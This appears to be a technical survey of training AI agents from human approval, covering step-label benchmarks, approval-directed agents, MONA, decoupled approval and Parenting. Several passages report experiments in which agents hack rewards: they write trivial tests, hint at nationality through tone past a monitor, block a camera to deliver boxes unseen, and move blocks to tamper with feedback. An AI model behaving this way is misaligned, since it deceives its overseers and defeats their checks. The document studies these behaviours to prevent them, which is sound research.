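Across solutions to a set of maths problems, the two kinds of score had a correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.71 among solutions with the right answer and only 0.39 among those with the wrong answer. The overall correlation is higher because both scores tend to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. When the answer is known to be wrong, the value is a much weaker guide to what a person would think of the working.

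On ProcessBench, the model of correctness scored 57.5 and the model of success scored 25.3. But when they were used to pick the best of 64 solutions written by a weaker language model, both found a right answer 47.2% of the time. Multiplying the two models' scores together raised the ProcessBench result to 63.0 and the rate of right answers to 49.8%, so each model's scores contained information that the other's lacked.

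### Human labels for agents that use tools

Unlike a bad line in a proof, a bad step by an agent that uses tools may be hard to undo, for example if it sends an email or deletes a file. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five language models. The teachers gave +1 to a correct step that made progress, −1 to a wrong or harmful one and 0 to a reasonable step that achieved little, such as opening a valid link that turned out to be dead. Two teachers labelled each run separately and agreed on 89% of steps.

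The study contains no value estimates, but the outcome of a run is a very crude one, based on a single continuation.

| Type of task | Wrong steps in successful runs | Correct steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Web research (GAIA) | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 8.0% | 47.3% |

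Success was good evidence that almost every step in a run was right, but failure was much weaker evidence about any particular step. If anything, the labelling rules make this difference look smaller than it is, because after a mistake, teachers also marked every step that depended on it as wrong until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. This rule brings the labels closer to values, since steps that build on a mistake are unlikely to lead to success even when they are done competently.

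The teachers could also see labels suggested by three language models. A separate group labelled 100 of the runs without these suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps, so the suggestions probably didn't distort the results much.

Simple accuracy is a misleading measure of how well a program judges steps, because most steps are correct. In the human-labelled benchmark that accompanies *SeekJudge* (2026), only about 500 of roughly 5,000 steps are errors, so a program that approved every step would be right about 90% of the time. Judgements of steps are also less clear-cut than judgements of outcomes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that automatic judges agreed less with people about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded, and attributes this to the first question being more subjective.

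### Digi-Q and human judgements of phone actions

Sampling many continuations from every step is expensive when the agent is using a live phone and real websites. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, instead trained a critic on recorded runs of an agent operating Android phones. The reward was 1 if another AI model judged the task complete and 0 otherwise. The critic learned Q and V by temporal-difference learning, and the researchers compared its advantages with human judgements of whether an action made progress. (This is the quantity that COACH takes a teacher's feedback to be.)

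They also trained a critic directly on the observed outcomes. Suppose the agent opens the right shop and then buys the wrong product. Training on outcomes gives both actions a target of 0. Temporal-difference learning instead bases the target for opening the shop on the estimated value of the shop's home page, which also reflects runs that succeeded from there. Opening the shop can therefore keep a high value even though this run failed.

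Bai and colleagues report that the temporal-difference critic's advantages matched human judgements well, while the outcome-fitted critic's were often wrong. The evidence they discuss is a figure showing several actions they selected. Such examples can illustrate a difference between the critics, but can't show how large or common it is.

They also ran a more systematic test, labelling 483 states by hand and checking how often each critic's advantage fell on the right side of its average. They plotted the accuracies without giving the figures, and in the text they concluded from this test only that Digi-Q beat a version that trained the whole network by temporal-difference learning. The claim that Digi-Q agrees with people better than a critic fitted to outcomes therefore rests mainly on the selected examples.

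The evidence that the critic was useful is firmer. Agents trained with it completed 58.0% of web-shopping tasks, compared with 37.5% for agents trained with the critic fitted to outcomes. But an AI model judged success on these tasks too, so the result doesn't measure agreement with people.

Bai and colleagues first trained their network to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen. Without this training, the critic's value estimates depended too little on the action. A critic that gives every action in a state the same value also gives every action an advantage of 0, so it can't predict which action a teacher would approve of.

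### Asking about success or about progress

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) put the two questions to the same judge. The judges and the "teacher" of the title were all AI models, and no person rated any action. The study used decision models, which answer a question with a choice or a score instead of free text.

The judges scored actions in a simulated household where an agent might have to put a heated mug on a table. One question asked how likely the task was to succeed after the action, and the other whether the action had made a useful contribution. The researchers used the simulator's records to identify actions that achieved a subgoal and actions that changed nothing. These are the average scores from one model, JEV, when it could see the whole run:

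| Action | Will the task succeed? | Did the action help? |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved a subgoal | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Changed nothing | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Answers to the question about success barely separate useful actions from useless ones. This judge could see how the run ended, so its answer was nearly the same for every action. An ordinary value estimate is made without seeing the ending, so the table probably understates how well such an estimate separates them.

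The training results support this reading. Liu and colleagues used JEV's scores to help train a small language model on these tasks. With outcome rewards alone, the model succeeded 72.8% of the time. When JEV could see the whole run, adding its answers about whether each action helped raised the success rate to 82.9%, while adding its answers about success lowered it to 69.3%. When JEV could see only the run up to the action, the two questions worked about equally well, at 78.3% and 79.0%.

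JEV completed only 42.9% of the tasks when it chose the actions, partly because it favored the easier part of a task. In one run, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Given only the run so far, JEV scored putting the cold mug in the cabinet at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Liu and colleagues report that, given the whole run, JEV scored these actions at 0.60 and 0.76, respectively.

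People who label recorded runs can often see what happened next, so their judgements may shift in the same way. To test this, researchers would have to ask people both questions about the same actions, with and without showing them the rest of the run.

### Which steps value predicts

How well a value estimate predicts approval depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake, how hard the task is for the agent, and what the teacher has to judge. The table assumes a teacher who labels steps the way Fan and colleagues' teachers did.

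| Kind of step | Likely label | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake that the agent can't undo | Wrong | Low |
| Mistake that the agent usually repairs | Wrong | High |
| Sound step in a task the agent can usually finish | Correct | High |
| Sound step in a task the agent usually fails | Correct | Low |
| Reasonable search that finds nothing | Neutral | Little changed |

Value agrees with the label in the first and third rows. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file loses both the teacher's approval and its chance of success. The second and fourth rows show the two errors from the prime-factor example. The evidence for these errors is strong in mathematics, where researchers have compared success rates with many human labels. Such comparisons are still scarce for agents that operate phones and computers.

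The change in value is a better guide when teachers judge progress. It is close to 0 for the fruitless search and negative after a mistake, even if the agent will probably recover. It is of little use in tasks the agent nearly always fails, because the value is already near 0 and can hardly fall after a bad step, while a teacher can still tell a bad step from a sound one. RePO assumes that teachers also mark down a sound step if the agent is likely to make mistakes later, which would bring their judgements closer to the step's value. Instructions to mark only whether a step is correct should move their judgements further from it.

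## Training an agent on predicted approval

An approval model's errors do little harm when it is only used to forecast labels. They matter more once the agent takes whichever action the model scores highest, because that action tends to be one the model overrates. Even a model that predicts approval perfectly passes on the teacher's mistakes, including a needless fear of the drop.

### Taking the action a teacher would rate highest

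TAMER chooses the action it predicts a human teacher will approve of most, based on feedback the teacher gives through key presses. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the same rule for much more capable agents in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, hosted on the website Arbital. The agent would estimate the rating a teacher would give each possible action after considering it at length, then take the action with the highest expected rating.

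One objection is that such an agent acts only on ideas that look good to both it and the teacher, so the weaker of the two limits its decisions. In chess, it would play the moves the teacher thinks are good, which may not be the ones that win.

Christiano mainly replies that the rating is mostly hypothetical. The agent predicts what the teacher would conclude after hours of thought, even if the real decision takes a second. One teacher can also cover many agents. The teacher can judge smaller decisions, too. Someone who can't pick the best chess move may still be able to say which lines of play deserve a closer look, and a program that makes billions of such choices well could play far better than its teacher. Finally, the teacher can get help from computers, assistants and earlier approval-directed agents.

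Christiano's 2016 Arbital article *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns this into a procedure. The agent takes about 99% of its proposed actions directly. For the rest, a second program decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does, a person scores both the proposal and the challenge, with other approval-directed agents as advisers. Christiano hopes that a person with such advisers can judge a plan as if they were as clever as the advisers, but acknowledges that the need for human understanding may make the agent perform worse. For example, it is easier to train a drone on how well it flies than on how well it can justify each motor command.

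Advisers may not be enough for an agent doing original research. It may consider ideas the teacher has never met, and a learned model of the teacher would have no sound basis for rating them. Imagined approval might still govern how the agent behaves without having to settle every technical question. A physicist, for example, may refuse to fudge a result because an admired mentor prized honesty, even if the mentor could never have followed the physics. The physicist also won't trick the mentor into thinking them honest, because the plan already seems shameful by the mentor's standards. An agent that cared only about the rating it would eventually receive would have no such reason to avoid the trick. The analogy doesn't explain how to build an agent like the physicist, or what would correct the imagined mentor if it drifted from the real one.

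An agent can also choose badly when its teacher rates actions by outcomes the teacher knows in advance. The 2014 Arbital essay describes an agent deciding whether to cross a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, when the agent believes the teacher knows whether it will. The same problem arises in the two-route example. Suppose the chance of slipping, p, is 0.03 on each step beside the drop, and the teacher knows whether the agent will slip. The teacher gives 1 to the route that will turn out better and 0 to the other. The agent would fall on about 6% of walks along the short route, so it expects a rating of 0.94 for that route and 0.06 for the long one. It takes the short route, although that route is worth −0.41 on average and the long one is worth 2. It would do the same at any chance of a fall below one half.

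Christiano suggests two remedies. The teacher can rate the decision based on what the agent knew at the time, or can make the ratings reflect the stakes, with a very bad rating for a fall and a small penalty for needless caution.

### MONA: a short horizon with far-sighted approval

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. It targets hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved reward later.

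Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

r(s,a) + V(s′)

where V(s′) is the return the agent itself will go on to collect from the next state. (Discounting is left out here.) MONA instead favours the action with the highest

r(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

where r_A is the teacher's opinion of how much the action helps with what comes later. As with TAMER, any foresight has to come from the teacher. If disabling the sensor doesn't seem useful to the teacher, it earns no approval, and the reward it would make possible three steps later plays no part in the decision.

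The teacher doesn't have to recognise the hack for this to work. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another AI model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times and then code that did nothing except pass it. With the same feedback under MONA, it wrote varied tests and better code.

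Approval can also come from a value function. Let V_teacher be the return the teacher would collect by following their own policy, and let r_A be its expected value in the next state. The quantity the agent maximises is then

r(s,a) + V_teacher(s′) = Q_teacher(s,a)

In every state, the agent takes the action that would be best if the teacher took over afterwards. The teacher's action is always one of the options, so the agent's choice is worth at least as much. By the policy improvement theorem, an agent that chooses this way in every state does at least as well as the teacher overall, and if the teacher's policy is optimal, so is the agent's. An agent that imitated the teacher could match them but not do better.

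Suppose the ground is firm and the teacher always takes the long route out of habit, but values both routes correctly. Q_teacher is 6 for the short route and 2 for the long one, so the agent takes the short route and does better than its teacher. If the teacher instead believes that p is 0.03, Q_teacher falls to −0.41 for the short route and stays at 2 for the long one, so the agent takes the long route. The theorem assumes that approval contains the true values of the teacher's policy, and this assumption fails when the teacher has a false belief about the dynamics.

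### When approval depends on outcomes

Letting the agent carry on and measuring how much reward it collects would be the most accurate way to find out whether an action helps, but r_A would then equal V(s′), the agent's own future return. MONA's formula would become the ordinary one, and training would reward the same hacks as ordinary training.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to form approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

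| How the teacher judges an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | They reject plans they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | They reject good plans they can't follow |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee the reward from a hack without mentioning the hack |
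| Finishes the task and looks at the reward | The agent may nudge them into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Christiano lists hindsight as a possible aid for the teacher, and it belongs near the bottom of this table. Hindsight makes ratings more accurate when the outcome is a fair measure of the action, but it makes hacking possible again when the agent can influence that measure.

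An experiment with invented loan applications shows the danger. A language model summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. By design, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the agent to hint at nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. The agent trained with MONA didn't do this, and scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

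The researchers then changed only the source of approval. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent still looked just one step ahead, but it again learned to hint at nationality because the hints influenced the frozen copy.

### Camera Dropbox

The clearest figures come from Camera Dropbox, a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that behaves as intended delivers one box. An agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then delivering both boxes undetected.

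Farquhar and colleagues simulated the teacher. They wrote down the intended reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further one, and computed the best policy for it from a complete model of the grid. They used that policy's values as the teacher's approval. The agent still received the flawed reward at each step.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network agent, taken from files the MONA researchers released. Under ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA with exact approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures are averages over ten training runs of about a million steps each. Heath did not repeat the full runs, so the figures confirm the original findings but do not independently replicate them.

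The difference comes from what training rewards, not just from which actions the agent tried. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. However, they used the most favourable kind of teacher, one whose values already contained the intended goal.

The agent had to look further ahead to do the task well when approval was less accurate. The researchers added random noise to the teacher's values and let the agent count real rewards over several steps before relying on approval. Lengthening this horizon made up for some of the noise but also made hacking more common. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

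MONA has other limits. An agent can still mislead the teacher with a single action, or happen on a long hack in which every step looks good. The agent also won't learn plans that are good only for reasons the teacher can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts at the time. In 2025 they argued that existing systems probably didn't need MONA, because designers could still detect and correct most hacks.

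### A pilot with learned approval

In practice, approval usually has to come from a model that is itself learned and imperfect. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers trained on recorded behaviour. One estimated the probability that a step belonged to an intended run, the other the probability that it belonged to a hacked one. The agent's reward was the difference:

approval = P(intended) − P(hacked)

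No people gave feedback, and the classifiers needed examples that a person or program had already identified as hacks. They can't be used to test one of MONA's main advantages, that the teacher doesn't have to recognise a hack.

| Training | Steps | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | About 1,000,000 | 0% | 99.9% |
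| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked the reward, but it failed the task in most episodes. Weak training could explain both results. Blocking the camera and then delivering two boxes takes more skill than delivering one, and this agent could rarely deliver one. An episode can last 50 steps, so 1,536 training steps may cover only about 30 full-length attempts. Even Heath's longest runs had 3,072 steps, less than a third of one percent of the original training. Most settings had only one run, so luck may explain some of the differences between them.

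Heath acknowledges these problems and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent. The pilot therefore gives little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. A useful comparison would be an agent given ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent hardly hacked either, the pilot's zero hacking rate would not be due to approval. Training with the learned approval for a million steps would then show whether the agent learns the task, the hack or neither.

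### Asking about an action the agent did not take

MONA assumes that the teacher's rating reaches the agent intact. An agent that can interfere with the rating itself might do so in a single step, which a short horizon doesn't prevent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a remedy. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the teacher about the other, k. The rating then changes only the probability of k:

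Δθ = η × (rating of k) × ∇π(s,k) / π(s,k)

This applies the COACH update to the action in the question. Suppose a cautious teacher rates the long route +1 and the short route −1, but setting out on the short route jolts the rating device, making it add 5 to whatever the teacher enters.

| Route taken | Rating received for short | Rating received for long |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 6 |
| Long | −1 | 1 |

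If the agent always asks about the route it has taken, it compares 4 for the short route with 1 for the long one and learns to take the short route. If the question is independent of the action, the long route scores 2 points more whichever route the agent takes. The extra 5 points give neither answer an advantage, so they cancel out on average, just as V(s) does in the policy gradient.

The proof requires the interference to add the same amount to every rating. It fails if an action can raise only its own rating, for example by persuading the teacher that the action was a good idea.

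Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks. The teacher was again simulated. Its approval of an action was that action's Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions, using Q-values learned by an agent trained earlier on secure rewards.

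| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training, secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is presumably due to accidents. Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval over a single step, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Each result averages only two training runs. In a version based on Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

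Decoupling protects the teacher's opinion, whether or not it is right. In the jolted-device example, it makes the agent faithfully copy the teacher's caution. It may even make a false fear harder to correct, because the teacher often has to rate an action the agent hasn't taken. Uesato and colleagues note that this requires the teacher to imagine the result. A teacher who believes the ground is slippery will imagine the agent falling on the short route.

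### Parenting with longer and longer clips

*Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019) combines four techniques and aims to let the agent eventually move beyond the teacher's judgements. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent stops and asks the teacher to choose between two possible actions. Elsewhere, it records clips of its behaviour and asks which of two is better. It learns a policy directly from the answers, without first learning a reward. Once that policy has settled, the agent moves on to longer clips, a step called maturation.

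The first clips contain one action. In a two-step clip, the new policy chooses the first action and the finished one-step policy chooses the second. The teacher's answer trains only the first choice. The teacher sees a promising action followed by one they already know is good, which may reveal an advantage they would have missed by seeing the first action alone.

Frye and Feige's simulated teacher scored a clip of n steps by

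Σ r + V_p(sₙ) − V_p(s₀)

where V_p is the value of the teacher's own safe policy, computed from the task. A longer clip replaces more of the teacher's estimate with rewards the teacher can see. If the answers are perfect and each policy settles before the next begins, the process is the same as value iteration, a standard way to compute the best policy:

V₁(s) = max [r + V_p(s′)], then Vₙ(s) = max [r + Vₙ₋₁(s′)]

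The first line is the one-step improvement that MONA makes when approval is the teacher's value function. Each further round improves on it again.

In a simulated garden, the teacher's policy was to walk clockwise and water any dry plants, which achieved about two waterings per ten-step episode. After training on clips of up to four steps, with 1,000 questions at each length, the agent did almost as well as an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which managed more than five waterings. The ordinary agent's task was easier because the researchers had removed a bucket it could have used to make the garden merely look watered.

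Asking for guidance in unfamiliar places kept the agent safer while it learned. On an island surrounded by water, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning drowned about 2,300 times before it found the best policy. With cautious settings, the parented agent drowned 0.6 times on average and asked for guidance about 49 times. A program that never made mistakes provided all of this guidance.

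### What a teacher's caution costs

Suppose the ground is firm but the teacher is sure that p is 0.03. The scores below use Frye and Feige's formula without V_p(s₀), which is the same for both clips.

| Steps shown | Short route | Long route | Teacher prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.41 | 2 | Long |
| 2 | 2.73 | 2 | Short |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | Short |

The preference reverses once some of the danger is past, as it did with the teacher who expected the agent to blunder. Maturation would therefore correct the mistaken caution and gain the agent 4 points per walk, even if the teacher continued to believe the ice was there.

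This depends on the teacher judging outcomes. Frye and Feige treat their score as the teacher's total advantage, the sum of Q_p − V_p over the clip. But the score and the total advantage can differ when outcomes depend on chance, just as regret and the change in expected return can. Measured by advantage, setting out on the short route is a mistake that loses 2.41 points. The agent makes no choices after that, so a teacher who judges decisions by advantage will prefer the long route however long the clips are.

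Judging by results is also risky when the fear is justified. If p is 0.03, about 97% of two-step clips still show the agent safe, and the teacher prefers the short route in each of those comparisons. The training gives every answer equal weight, so a rare fall counts no more than any other clip, even though it loses the agent 100 points.

The middle course in Farquhar and colleagues' work avoids this. The agent averages the real rewards over a few steps, including falls, and then adds the teacher's approval of where it ends up. The next table compares the true values of the routes that agents would learn from this teacher, assuming that the teacher's estimate of p stays at 0.03.

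| Real p | One-step approval (MONA or decoupled) | Two steps of real reward, then approval | Two-step clips judged by results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Long, 2 | Short, 6 | Short, 6 |
| 0.03 | Long, 2 | Long, 2 | Short, −0.41 |
| 0.1 | Long, 2 | Long, 2 | Short, −14.61 |

One-step approval loses 4 points on firm ground and nothing on slippery ground. The agent in the middle column makes the right choice every time, but it has to learn the real p by walking beside the drop and sometimes falling. A longer horizon also brought hacking back in Camera Dropbox. A designer could accept these risks in a task with a trustworthy reward and a simulator. If the agent can manipulate the reward, losing 4 points because the teacher is nervous may be better.

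The 4 points are a loss only if the teacher wants what the reward describes. A teacher who dislikes the edge itself may score the short route as low as a teacher who fears a slip does. Longer clips could help to tell the two apart, because they would change the preference only of a fearful teacher who judges by results.
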